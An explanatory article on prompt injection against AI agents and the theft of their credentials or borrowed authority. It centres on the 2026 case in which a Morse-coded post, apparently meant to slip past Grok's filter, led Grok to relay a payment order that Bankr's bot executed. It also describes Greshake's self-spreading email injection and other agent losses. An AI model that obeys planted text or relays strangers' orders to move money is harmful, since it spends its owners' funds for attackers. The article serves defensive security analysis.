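# Prompt injection and the theft of an AI agent's credentials

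## What prompt injection is and why agents hold credentials

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that generates text by continuing the text it is given. The attacker writes something that the model treats as an instruction from a person entitled to give one. When such software could only write replies, the usual result was a wrong or embarrassing reply. Many current systems also send mail, run commands and move money, so they need credentials, such as passwords or keys, to prove to other systems that their requests are authorised. An attacker who can plant text where such a system will read it may be able to obtain the credentials or get the system to use them for him. In May 2026 an attacker used a post on X to empty the crypto wallet linked to the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot, without holding the wallet's key.

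### How an agent works

A language model alone turns text into more text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so its output causes actions. Simon Willison settled on nearly the same wording in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), after collecting 211 definitions from people on Twitter.

Suppose a mail assistant has access to its owner's inbox and calendar, and the owner asks it to arrange lunch with the colleague who wrote this morning. The software around the model, often called the harness, combines the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool (search the inbox, read the calendar, send a message) and the owner's request into one text. This text is the context window, and it is all the text the model has when it produces its next output. The model outputs a short structured request that names a tool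 and its inputs, here a search of the inbox for the colleague's name. The harness runs the search and adds the result, including the full text of the colleague's email, to the context window. The model then runs again on the longer text and outputs a request to read Thursday's calendar, and the harness adds that result too. On the next round the model outputs a request to send a reply, the harness sends it, and the loop stops.

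The harness, not the model, connects to the mail server, and it can attach the credential to each request without the credential appearing in the context window. Developers decide whether their products work this way.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The colleague's email and the owner's request end up in the same context window, and current models do not reliably distinguish instructions from information. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes the problem to how people build applications. Developers combine their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt, then treat the model's response as if a firm boundary had separated the two.

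In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the application, while in indirect prompt injection he places it in material the agent reads as it works, such as a web page, an email or a post. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, where one candidate hides a line in his CV instructing the model to approve him for interview, and the model approves him. With the mail assistant, anyone who knows the owner's address can put text into the context window by sending a message. The owner makes no mistake and may see nothing odd, because a web page or an email can contain text that people don't see but a model still reads.

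The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had posted examples that used GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. He asked the model to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to ignore that task and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, even when Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the sentence might contain a trick. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the term in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and argued that the trick was a security flaw in any product built this way. He took the examples from Goodside and linked to a recent academic paper on the same weakness, so he mainly contributed by naming the problem and raising the alarm about it.

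Willison modelled the name on SQL injection, an old attack on databases. If a careless program pastes what a visitor types into a web form straight into a database command, the visitor can type a command and the database will run it. Programmers know how to prevent this by sending the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats it as a command. Willison hoped for a similar separation in language models. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted that he had no idea how to beat the attack reliably. In April 2023 he added a note to the first post saying that the separation looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models of the time.

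On 15 September 2022, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post mentioning remote work. Willison recorded that members of the public soon got it to repeat its initial instructions and post a threat against the president from the startup's account. The case falls between direct and indirect injection because these people addressed the bot themselves but had no authority from the company that ran it.

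In November 2022, Perez and Ribeiro studied the attack systematically in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. Their framework, PromptInject, assembles attack prompts from parts and tests whether they cause goal hijacking, where the planted text replaces the model's task, or prompt leaking, where the model prints its developer's hidden instructions. An attacker with little skill could achieve both against GPT-3 with simple handwritten inputs. Prompt leaking can expose a credential if the developer has written one into the hidden instructions.

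In this early work, attackers mostly typed their text straight to the model. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attackers who instead plant instructions in content that the model reads while working for someone else, and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for this. They built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models that could read and send email, read an address book, fetch web pages and keep notes. In one test, a planted email led the assistant to look up the owner's contacts and send them the same email, which other assistants might then read and spread in the same way, like a computer worm. They also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, a real product that could read the page open in the user's browser. It followed instructions hidden in that page, including kinds that its filters blocked when a user typed them into the chat. The mock tools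 returned prepared content and touched no real mailbox, so these demonstrations showed that the attack was possible but not how often it would succeed.

### The credentials an agent holds

A mail server requires credentials before it lets a program read an inbox. If the owner had to type a password at every step, an AI agent would save no work, so the owner delegates access in advance. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) list calendar management among the everyday office tasks for agents, and expect such agents to need delegated access to several data sources at once. Hobbyists have given agents broader access. In *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, Goldman (2026) describes a free agent program that reads its owner's messages, sends email and books tickets. A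 Georgetown researcher told her that more access makes such systems both more interesting and more dangerous.

Four kinds of credential recur in the cases.

| Credential | What it permits | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| API key: a string that a service issues to a program or its developer | Whatever the account behind it may do through the service's programming interface, unless the issuer set narrower limits | The owner deletes or replaces it; many keys have no expiry date |
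| OAuth access token: a string that a service issues with the account owner's approval | Actions within a stated scope, for example reading mail but not deleting it | It expires, or the service revokes it |
| Session cookie: a string that a website stores in the browser after login | Nearly everything the logged-in person can do on that site | The person logs out, or the site ends the session |
| Private key: the secret number that signs transactions from a crypto wallet | Moving everything in the wallet | Nothing; the owner can only move the assets to a new wallet |

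OAuth is a standard that lets an account owner give a program access without sharing a password. According to Booth and colleagues, it is also the main way of authorising agents under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. The mail assistant's software asks the owner for permission, and the owner approves. The software exchanges that approval for an access token at an authorisation server. It then presents the token with every request, and the mail server checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers the request. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) gives a sample access token that lasts one hour.

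Their document also defines a "bearer" credential as one that anyone who has it can use in any way that any other holder can, with no further proof of identity. API keys and session cookies usually work this way. A wallet's private key differs because the wallet's software sends out only a signature, never the key, so someone who intercepts one transaction cannot sign another. But a thief who copies the key itself can sign anything, and the owner is no better off than with a stolen API key.

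### Extraction and borrowed authority

An attacker who gets an agent to follow planted text can exploit the agent's credentials in two ways. In credential extraction, the attacker obtains the credentials and can then use them without the agent. In borrowed authority, the credentials stay where they are, and the agent uses them for the attacker.

An attacker can extract a secret only if it is somewhere the agent can read, and secrets easily end up there. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, trace how a key that a user pastes once into a chat can spread into conversation history, logs, stored memories and error messages. They work for Corvic AI, whose product keeps keys away from the model, so they have a commercial interest in the warning.

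Suppose the owner of the mail assistant pasted its access token into the chat during set-up, and an attacker's email leads the assistant to include that token in a reply. The attacker can then use the token to access the mail server from his own computer, even when the assistant is switched off. If the token's scope covers deleting mail, he can delete mail even if the developer never gave the assistant a tool for that. His access lasts until the token expires or someone revokes it, which could take less than an hour, or years for a forgotten API key. If the assistant also leaked the refresh token, a second string that programs use to obtain new access tokens, he can use it to keep his access after the first token expires.

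The owner then has to rotate the credential (revoke the old one and issue a new one) and search the server's records for requests that did not come from the assistant. Deleting the attacker's email has no effect on the stolen copy, but it is still necessary because the new credential can leak the same way.

Now suppose the harness keeps the access token out of the context window, and the attacker's email gets the assistant to forward every message that mentions an invoice to an outside address. The model outputs an ordinary forwarding request, the harness attaches the token, and the server sends the messages. The attacker gets the messages but not the token. To get anything more, he needs the assistant to run again with his text in its context window, and even then he is limited to what its tools can do. David C therefore tells designers to estimate the damage by imagining that the attacker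 has direct access to those tools.

Rotating the access token does not help in this case, because the harness picks up the new token and the assistant uses it to forward the next invoice. The owner has to stop the attack by deleting the email, preventing the assistant from reading strangers' mail, or removing the forwarding tool. If the agent has saved part of the attack in its memory, the owner has to clear that too. In another of their tests, Greshake and colleagues planted text that led the mock assistant to save part of the attack in its notes. After a reset the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read its notes from the last conversation, and then it followed the planted text again.

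The two attacks can overlap. An attacker who borrows an assistant's authority might have it forward a password-reset message, which would give the attacker a login of their own. Borrowing can also be as harmful as theft. Kenney and colleagues point out that an agent that holds no secret can still carry out an authorised and destructive operation. If that operation is a transfer out of a crypto wallet, the attacker needs to succeed only once.

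### The confused deputy

Long before language models, computer security used the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on how people used the programming language, and Tymshare's staff had given it permission to write to any file in its own directory so that it could save them. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write there, and the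 compiler overwrote the billing records.

The customer never had the right to access that file, but the compiler had it and used it for him. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the company and the customer, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given action. A program is now called a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its legitimate authority to do something they have no authority to do themselves.

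Tymshare first patched the system so that the compiler could declare which of its two authorities applied, but some programs turned out to need more than two. Hardy preferred a design in which the customer gives the compiler an unforgeable reference instead of a file name. The reference both identifies the file and carries the customer's own permission to write to it, so a customer without permission to write to the billing file would have had no reference to give.

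The mail assistant closely fits this description. It has its owner's authority over the mailbox, and it reads messages from anyone who emails that address. When it forwards the invoices, the mail server checks the access token and finds it valid, much as the operating system did with the compiler's permission. The request doesn't show that a stranger prompted it. Extraction starts from the same confusion, since the agent uses its own permission to read a secret for someone who isn't allowed to read it.

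Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to an agent. His compiler used separate pieces of code to write statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could give each the right authority. In an agent, the owner's request and the stranger's email go into the same model, which produces a single output. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and argues that engineers can fix the classical flaw but can only make this one less likely and less damaging. He suggests that a language model may be a poor choice for systems where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

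## How posts on X emptied the wallet linked to Grok's account

The theft of May 2026 involved two programs from different companies. Grok replies in public to people who mention its account on X. Bankr is a trading bot that reads posts on X and buys, sells or sends crypto tokens when it finds an order from an account with a Bankr wallet. The attacker got Grok to post a sentence, and Bankr treated it as an order from the owner of Grok's wallet. In March 2025, someone had also manipulated Grok to take a much smaller sum from the same wallet, and Bankr had then stopped responding to Grok's posts. By May 2026, Bankr's software no longer had that block.

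### How Bankr takes orders

When an X account first addresses @bankrbot, Bankr creates a crypto wallet for it on Base, a blockchain. Users don't have to install software, store a private key or approve each payment, as they usually would if they set up a wallet themselves. The wallets come from a supplier called Privy, which describes them as server wallets that its software ties to the user's X account and manages on the user's behalf. Users can also manage the wallet on Bankr's website by logging in with their X account.

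From then on, a user can spend money by posting. Bankr's founder, who goes by 0xDeployer or Deployer, once demonstrated this by publicly asking the bot to buy $300 of a crypto token, and ForkLog reported that the bot made the purchase. Privy's guide for developers building similar bots uses a language model to interpret the user's request and Privy's wallets to carry it out. A bot built this way is an agent whose context window can include strangers' posts and whose tools include one that signs transactions.

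Bankr needs some proof that an order comes from the wallet's owner, and for orders on X it relies on the account that published the post. This works fairly well for a person's account, because a stranger needs the password or a stolen session cookie to post from it. But Grok's account publishes text that a language model generates in reply to whoever mentions it, so a stranger can influence what it posts without logging in.

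0xDeployer said that Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's, so nobody at xAI had to ask for one. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr's explanation that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet", and adds that the wallet had no administrator at xAI. In practice, anyone who could get @grok to post the right sentence could spend the money.

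It is less clear who holds the private key. In the same statement, Bankr denied having custody of the wallet or holding its keys, but Base states in its developer documentation that Bankr stores and manages the keys for the wallets it offers to AI agents. The two descriptions may refer to different products, since the documentation concerns agents that people build with OpenClaw or Bankr. Whoever stored the key, Bankr could get a payment signed without a person approving it. No account of the thefts suggests that Grok ever had access to the key.

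### The first loss, in March 2025

Grok acquired a wallet soon after it arrived on X. *Grok's Million Dollar Moment is Loading*, by mleejr, reports that xAI opened the @grok account on the evening of 6 March 2025 and that Grok had launched a crypto token with Bankr by the next morning. A user had asked Grok to suggest a name for a token, and Grok proposed DebtReliefBot, with the ticker DRB, wording its reply as advice on what to tell Bankr.

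Reports differ on who gave the order to create the token. Peaster (2025) writes in *The Bankr $DRB Surge* that the user took Grok's suggestion and launched DRB through Bankr. Coinlive writes that Bankr mistook Grok's answer for an order. The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025) also describes Bankr acting on Grok's reply. Coinlive and The Block seem to be right, because the creator's share of the trading fees went to Grok's wallet, not the user's. If so, Bankr was already treating Grok's remarks as orders on the account's first full day.

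A Bankr rule nearly prevented the launch. At the time, an account had to hold 5 million of Bankr's own crypto tokens, worth about $1,000, before it could create a new token. Grok's wallet did not have enough, so someone from the Bankr community sent it the required amount, and the launch went ahead. Sending tokens on a blockchain requires only the recipient's address, so this person could give Grok's wallet a new ability without permission from xAI or any action by Grok.

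Bankr created DRB through Clanker, a program that issues crypto tokens on Base and sets up a market for each one. Clanker pays part of the trading fees to the wallet associated with the new token. DRB became popular as the first token that Grok had named, and within three days its total market value reached $38 million. Users got Grok to name 16 more. 0xDeployer said Grok had earned $270,000 in those three days, according to ForkLog. By 13 March, the fees had passed half a million dollars, according to blockchain data that The Block consulted.

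The first theft came later on 7 March, early in this boom. Peaster reports that a user manipulated Grok into handing over the trading fees that had built up in the wallet, worth about 4 ETH (ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain). That was probably around $7,000 at the time. OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025), an entry from 18 March about an unrelated theft, values 55 ETH at about $100,000, or about $1,800 each. The price on 7 March will have been somewhat different, but not by enough to make this a large theft.

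The attacker's method is less certain than the loss. The attacker reportedly put the instruction in an image, and Grok repeated the text to Bankr, but Peaster mentions only a prompt. Cryptoast's *Plus de 200 000 dollars volés à une IA*, a French report on the 2026 theft, mentions earlier attacks of the same type, including one that used text on an image, but does not give a date or name a victim.

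Bankr then stopped responding to Grok. Its founder, 0xDeployer, announced that the purpose was to protect Grok's future fees. He told The Block that Grok was "not built to responsibly manage its own wallet and safeguard its funds". These statements show that by March 2025 Bankr understood the danger of taking payment orders from Grok. The change also ended the run of accidental launches, which The Block presented as its main purpose.

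The block stopped Grok's posts from moving money out of the wallet, but fees kept coming in as people traded DRB. Peaster reported that the wallet had collected more than $600,000 in further fees. This made it a more attractive target after the first theft, and its safety depended on Bankr continuing to ignore Grok's account. 0xDeployer suggested using the money to buy and destroy DRB, while xAI's intentions were unknown.

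### The transfer of 4 May 2026

Most reports say the second theft involved a gift, a coded post, a reply from Grok and a transfer, in that order. The evidence for these steps varies. Base keeps a public record of the transfer, and Bankr's founder has explained how the wallet worked and discussed the missing block. The attacker deleted the coded post, so descriptions of its contents are second-hand.

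The gift was a Bankr Club membership, issued as an NFT (non-fungible token), a unique crypto token that a company can use like a membership card. When Peaster wrote about DRB in March 2025, Bankr was preparing the club and planned to issue 1,000 memberships. By 2026, membership reportedly gave a wallet wider powers in Bankr's system. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker, using the address ilhamrafli.base.eth, sent a membership NFT to Grok's wallet, which activated the full set of transfer functions.

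CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports instead that, at this step, the attacker found a membership NFT already in the wallet. It also reports that the NFT widened the wallet's transfer privileges, as in the other account. The blockchain records who sent each NFT and when, which should settle the disagreement, but neither report identifies the transaction. According to John, in *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet*, Grok's account also posted that the attack followed the NFT's arrival. That post is weak evidence, since a chatbot on X can easily repeat what other users have written about an event.

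Accounts also conflict on what the membership changed. Rivera Campos (2026), in *How Grok got prompt-injected*, writes that it let the wallet bypass the standard limits on transfers and swaps. Zealynx's *Indirect prompt injection* describes a bigger change, from a read-only wallet to one that could send and trade. Both articles come from companies that sell security testing for AI systems, and neither cites Bankr's rules for the period. Grok's wallet had paid out about 4 ETH in March 2025, before the club existed. If a wallet without membership could not make transfers in 2026, Bankr must have restricted them after that payout. Otherwise, the membership raised a limit or mattered less than these accounts suggest. CryptoSlate treats the membership as one part of the wallet's permissions, not the full explanation.

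Once the NFT was in the wallet, the attacker posted a message to Grok on X. The message reportedly asked Grok to translate a payment order written in Morse code, and included some confusing formatting. CryptoSlate could not examine the post because the attacker had deleted it. John writes that nobody saved the exact text, and mentions Morse code only as a technique from similar attacks. The Morse code detail is plausible and appears in most reports, but it is based on what people on X said about the post.

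Cryptoast and Zealynx give different versions of the decoded order to Bankr, so at most one can be exact. Cryptoast's includes the receiving address, while Zealynx's gives the destination for the DRB as "my wallet". Since Grok posted the order, "my wallet" would ordinarily mean Grok's own, and Bankr would have had to infer from the conversation that the money should go to someone else.

Rivera Campos and Zealynx both argue that the attacker used Morse code to get past Grok's safety filter, which treated the dots and dashes as harmless. That is plausible, but neither shows that Grok would have refused the same sentence in plain English. In March 2025, Grok had readily written replies that mentioned Bankr.

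Grok translated the message and published the result in plain English, with Bankr's account tagged. Bankr treated the post as an order from the owner of Grok's wallet, then signed a transaction moving 3 billion DRB and sent it to the network. The transfer is publicly recorded in block 45543997 on Base, with the sending wallet, the receiving address and the amount. Bankr's account also announced the transfer on X. The blockchain record doesn't show why Bankr signed. The best source for that is Bankr's own statement that a prompt injection had led Grok to issue it a transfer instruction.

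### The sale and the return of the money

John, relying on posts by the X user Jeremybtc, reports that the attacker moved the DRB to a second wallet and sold it almost at once. The attacker's X account disappeared within minutes. MEXC, a crypto exchange that republished a news report on the case, says the sale went through another exchange, LBank, and that DRB's price crashed before returning to its usual level.

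Estimates of the value differ by a third or more.

| Source | Value of the 3 billion DRB |
|---|---|
| Rivera Campos | $150,000 to $174,000 |
| BeInCrypto | roughly $150,000, and near $174,000 at the time of transfer |
| John | about $174,000 |
| CryptoSlate | $155,000 to $200,000 |
| Cryptoast | about $210,000 |

AMBCrypto's *AI-linked wallet drained via prompt injection in Bankr exploit* gives a narrower range of $155,000 to $180,000, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* uses $200,000. These figures are the number of crypto tokens multiplied by a market price, and the price of DRB was changing quickly. About $150,000 to $200,000 is a fair estimate of the wallet's loss. The attacker probably received less than the tokens' market value, because few people traded DRB and selling 3 billion at once would push the price down before the sale was complete.

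Most of the money came back, but accounts differ on how much. 0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that he would discuss the remaining 20% with the DRB community. CryptoSlate also mentions reports that the attacker would keep some DRB as an informal bug bounty, a reward companies pay for reporting security flaws. According to MEXC's copy of the news report, Grok's wallet got everything back in ether and USDC, a crypto token that tracks the US dollar. These claims may be partly compatible, because the attacker had sold the DRB and the share returned depends on the price used to value the original 3 billion tokens.

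The DRB Task Force, a group involved with the crypto token, objected to Bankr's account of the return. The group told BeInCrypto that the attacker offered to give back 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details, and it called the case outright theft. Rivera Campos also writes that the money came back only after the community had traced the attacker. On this version, nobody had agreed to a reward in advance, and the "bounty" was the money the attacker kept after he was traced. Bankr's statement that 80% came back is consistent with the group's account but omits the pressure that reportedly led to the return.

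The dispute affects how reassuring the outcome is. The network could not reverse the transfer, so recovery depended on the attacker being identifiable, or at least believing that he was. Another attacker might have been more careful.

### What happened to the block on Grok

The block of March 2025 would have stopped Grok's reply from reaching the wallet. 0xDeployer said that an earlier version of Bankr's agent had a fixed rule to ignore replies from Grok, because one language model's output could carry an injection into another. Bankr later rewrote the agent completely and left the rule out. 0xDeployer did not say when the rewrite happened, so it's unclear how long the wallet was exposed.

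Bankr had little reason to invent such an embarrassing admission, though outsiders can't check the old code. Zealynx says that Bankr deliberately removed the rule before launch. But according to CryptoSlate and BeInCrypto, the founder described an omission during a rewrite, and Zealynx offers no other evidence of a deliberate choice. The failure is serious in either case, since Bankr had publicly explained fourteen months earlier why it needed the rule.

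After the theft, Bankr introduced a stricter block on Grok's account. It also pointed wallet owners to three optional controls, which limit what an API key can do, restrict the internet addresses that can use it, and switch off orders that arrive through replies on X. BeInCrypto presents these controls as new, while CryptoSlate reports that they were already available. At least some of them were, since Bankr's guidance *Safety & Access Control*, which predates the theft, describes API keys that can read balances and prices but cannot make transfers.

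The first two controls would not have stopped the transfer, because the order arrived as a post on X and the attacker used no API key. Switching off orders from X replies would have stopped it, but someone in charge of Grok's account would have had to do that, and the wallet had no administrator at xAI. An optional control gives little protection to a wallet that its supposed owner never asked for and may not be managing.

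Bankr's *Protecting Your Account*, a later support page, lists default limits of $500 for a single transaction and $500 over 24 hours, which apply however the order arrives. It also describes an optional list of permitted recipients, which is off by default. The limits are far below the value of the May transfer. They cap the loss from a false order but do not address why Bankr might accept one. The block on Grok covers only one account, and any other account on X that publishes a model's replies to strangers could create the same problem if Bankr gives it a wallet. Bankr also had other weaknesses, as a breach of 14 of its wallets on 19 May showed.

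### Which component failed

According to Bankr's statement, the injection happened at Grok, and Grok did publish the order. But translating a message and posting the answer is a fairly ordinary use of the account. Anyone on X may ask Grok for a translation, so it was not obeying someone who had no right to instruct it. It had no private key in its context window and no tool for moving money.

Grok's behavior can still be faulted. The AI Incident Database's summary says that the attacker allegedly asked it to relay the translation to Bankr as well as produce it. A more cautious chatbot would refuse to address a payment bot on a stranger's behalf, or would check its own output for commands after decoding a message. xAI could reasonably add such checks, but it can't know about every outside service that might treat Grok's posts as orders, because anyone can build one without telling xAI. It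 would also have to catch every code and paraphrase that leads to the same sentence. Bankr knew which accounts it had given wallets to, and it alone decided which posts to treat as orders.

Bankr mistakenly treated a public post as a signed order. A digital signature on a crypto transaction covers the recipient and the amount, and only someone with access to the private key can produce it. A post from @grok shows only that Grok's account published the words, not who chose them or whether anyone responsible for the wallet wanted the payment. The signature on the May transfer was technically valid, but Bankr's system produced it after accepting a post as authorisation.

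Vadim, an analyst quoted by Cryptoast, makes nearly the same argument. In his view, Bankr has operational control of the wallet and carries out whatever appears in Grok's feed. He argues that developers should not build systems that accept a model's text as permission to move money, and that smarter language models would not solve the problem. This is persuasive for Grok's account, where strangers influence nearly every reply. It is harder to apply to Bankr's ordinary users, who want to trade by writing a sentence and whose own posts are reasonable evidence of what they want. A language model has to interpret their orders too, but it doesn't have to decide who is entitled to give them.

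The definition of prompt injection fits Bankr better than Grok, because Bankr treated a stranger's text as an instruction from someone entitled to spend the money. Zealynx calls this a textbook confused-deputy problem. In Hardy's story, one compiler misused its permission to write to a file, whereas here two programs acted in turn. Grok posted as @grok on a stranger's behalf, and Bankr then got a payment signed for what it took to be Grok. The post on X was genuine and the transaction on Base was valid, so neither record would look wrong on its own. Zealynx recommends that Bankr check again that a payment is authorized when it receives the order, instead of relying on its trust in Grok.

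*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes comparing the payment's recipient and amount with limits that the agent's operator registered in advance, so that the verdict does not depend on how an attacker persuaded the agent.

The membership NFT exposed a separate flaw. If a wallet's powers depend on what it holds, strangers who can send it things can change its powers. Zealynx argues that permissions an attacker can trigger in this way are really "remote configuration changes". A membership card may be good evidence that someone paid for it, but it doesn't reliably show that the wallet's owner wants to remove a safety restriction, because the owner may have done nothing.

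The same weakness had appeared in March 2025, when a community member sent Grok's wallet the Bankr tokens it needed for a launch. The gift was probably friendly, and it made the wallet money. In both cases, Bankr checked what the wallet held but not whether its owner had chosen to acquire it. Bankr could have required the owner to accept a membership before changing any permissions. If CryptoSlate is right that the NFT was already in the wallet, the attacker exploited a privilege he had not granted himself, but Bankr's design was still flawed.

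### Why this was borrowed authority

Nothing in the reports suggests that the attacker obtained the private key in either theft. He also did not log in to Grok's X account, which served as the credential for giving Bankr orders. Grok posted his text from its own account, and Bankr's system signed the payment with the private key. Both cases therefore involved borrowed authority rather than credential extraction, although the result can fairly be called a theft.

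Blocking Grok was a sensible response both times because the attacker could spend from the wallet only while Grok would repeat his order and Bankr would accept it. Replacing the wallet's private key would not have stopped him while Bankr still accepted Grok's posts as orders. If a thief had copied the key, however, blocking Grok would not have stopped the theft.

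## Other losses by agents on X, and what caused them

Losses by crypto agents tend to look alike from outside. An agent's wallet sends tokens to a stranger, often just after an exchange of posts, and the blockchain records a valid signature. Nobody stole a key to take the money from Grok's wallet, as CryptoSlate pointed out in its headline, but a break-in or a mistake could leave much the same record.

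An investigator can distinguish the causes by asking whether hostile text changed what the agent did, whether someone got into the operator's systems, and whether the agent erred without anyone trying to mislead it. If the agent would have sent the same sum to an honest stranger in the attacker's place, the fault probably lies in how the agent works. More than one cause can apply, since an intruder may use his access to feed the agent hostile text. The operator's explanation needs some checking because the cause affects his reputation.

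### AIXBT: a break-in, according to its operator

AIXBT is an agent that comments on crypto markets on X. On 18 March 2025 it sent an attacker about 55 ETH, then worth about $100,000. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that the person who oversees the account, known as 0rxbt, blamed a "dashboard access hack" and denied that anyone manipulated the agent. He said the intruder got into a control dashboard and queued two malicious replies, and AIXBT then sent the ether. The money came from a "simulation wallet" used for building model portfolios, which evidently held real funds.

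According to the same article's summary, the maintainer said the attacker reached the wallet through malicious prompting, and the article's text suggests that a series of posts got AIXBT to pay. Both claims contradict the denial the article quotes. The article appeared on the day of the loss, before anyone had published a technical account.

The two versions are partly compatible. The intruder did prompt AIXBT in a loose sense, since the queued replies were text and AIXBT acted on them. But if 0rxbt is right, an ordinary X user could not have added anything to that queue. Training the model to ignore instructions in strangers' posts might not have helped, because the queued replies came through the operator's own channel.

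After the theft, 0rxbt's team paused the dashboard, changed servers and moved to new keys. Those steps fit a break-in, though a cautious operator might take them before knowing the cause. AIXBT's crypto token had also fallen by more than 21% that day, which gave 0rxbt a reason to prefer an explanation that didn't blame the agent. A break-in is still more likely than coaxing, because 0rxbt could see the system's records and the reports of coaxing cite no comparable evidence, but this conclusion depends on his account.

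### Lobstar Wilde: a forgotten balance

In February 2026 a man on X asked an agent called Lobstar Wilde for 4 SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency, worth about $320. The agent sent him about 52 million crypto tokens. Its developer, Nik Pash, had built it on OpenClaw and given it an X account, trading tools and a wallet with $50,000. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, Pash told the agent to make no mistakes, but also advised developers to shape an agent's personality and motives instead of telling it what not to do.

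Strangers soon created LOBSTAR, a crypto token named after the agent, and gave the agent's wallet 5% of the supply. The agent began routinely buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR at a time and sending it to people who begged in its replies.

In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (writing as pashpashpash) traces the error to a crash. One message in the agent's conversation contained a tool name longer than the model provider's 200-character limit. The provider then rejected every request that included this conversation, and the agent stopped. Before OpenClaw summarises a conversation that has grown too long, it normally prompts the agent to save important facts to files, but the crash bypassed that step. Pash tried to start the summary by hand, but that also needed a successful request to the model, so he had to open a new session.

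The agent still had its files, including its personality and notes, but it lost its knowledge of the 5% allocation because it had never written that down. Pash told it to catch up by reading its old conversations. From them it relearned its routine of buying tokens and giving them away, but not what its wallet held. Then the man asked for 4 SOL to treat an uncle with tetanus. The agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR, checked its balance only afterwards, and found 52 million tokens. It assumed it had just bought them all and sent them.

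Pash at first suspected prompt injection, but concluded that it was neither an injection nor an exploit. The test supports him, because the man's story led to a kind of gift the agent already made, and the agent would have sent the same 52 million tokens whether or not the story was true. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an entry labelled as AI-generated, says that the bot misread the request, but according to Pash it understood the request and misread its balance.

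Outsiders can confirm the transfer on the blockchain but not what happened inside the agent. Some traders wondered whether the transfer was a publicity stunt, and the attention did bring in trading fees, which helped lift the wallet above $300,000 by the end of the weekend. Pash's explanation is credible because it is detailed and rather embarrassing for him, but it doesn't prove what happened.

Estimates of the loss depend on when the tokens are priced, as with the DRB from Grok's wallet. SolanaFloor counts about 53 million tokens and values them at $441,000, while Pash says roughly $450,000. By the time SolanaFloor published, the same tokens were worth almost $550,000 on paper, and an earlier, lower price would put the loss well below $441,000.

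The recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes and reportedly got only around $40,000. SolanaFloor suggests that the market was too thin for such a large sale. On many blockchain exchanges, a seller trades against a pool that holds both the token and a currency, and the price falls as he sells. In a common design, the pool keeps the product of its two holdings constant. If it holds X tokens and he sells S, then, ignoring fees, he receives X/(X+S) of the quoted value. The 53 million tokens were quoted at $441,000, so a return of $40,000 implies that X was about 5.3 million, a tenth of what he was selling. The real sale was probably messier, perhaps with several trades and other people trading in between, but a thin market can explain a gap this large without fraud.

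Pash also could not have sold the tokens for $441,000. He had put in $50,000, and the LOBSTAR allocation was a gift from strangers. A limit on the size of each payment would have prevented most of the loss, as it would have in a theft.

### The 14 Bankr wallets: cause unknown

On 19 May 2026, about two weeks after the second theft from Grok's wallet, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 of its wallets. It halted transactions and promised to reimburse the losses. Yellow's *Bankr Halts Trading After 14 Wallets Lose $150K To AI Attack* (2026) puts the losses at roughly $150,000, but according to Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026), some users reported losing as much as that from a single wallet, and nobody had confirmed the total. Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, linked three addresses holding $440,000 to the attacker, though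 some of that money may have come from elsewhere.

Yu is also usually cited for the theory that the attacker used prompt injection that exploited the trust between Grok and Bankr. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) reproduces his original post in Chinese, in which he credits the explanation to a reply from @bankrbot and adds only that the attack seemed to target Grok and Bankrbot. The theory therefore comes from Bankr's account, and attributing it to SlowMist adds little independent support.

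It is unclear whether a person at Bankr wrote the reply. The company posts announcements from @bankrbot, but its agent also answers users from the same account. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* (2026) describes the agent telling one user that his balances were already at zero. If the agent also wrote the reply, its explanation may have repeated what people had written about the theft of 4 May. Yellow nevertheless presents prompt injection as the cause. The Merkle adds that the attacker used encodings such as Morse code, a detail Yellow gives about the earlier theft.

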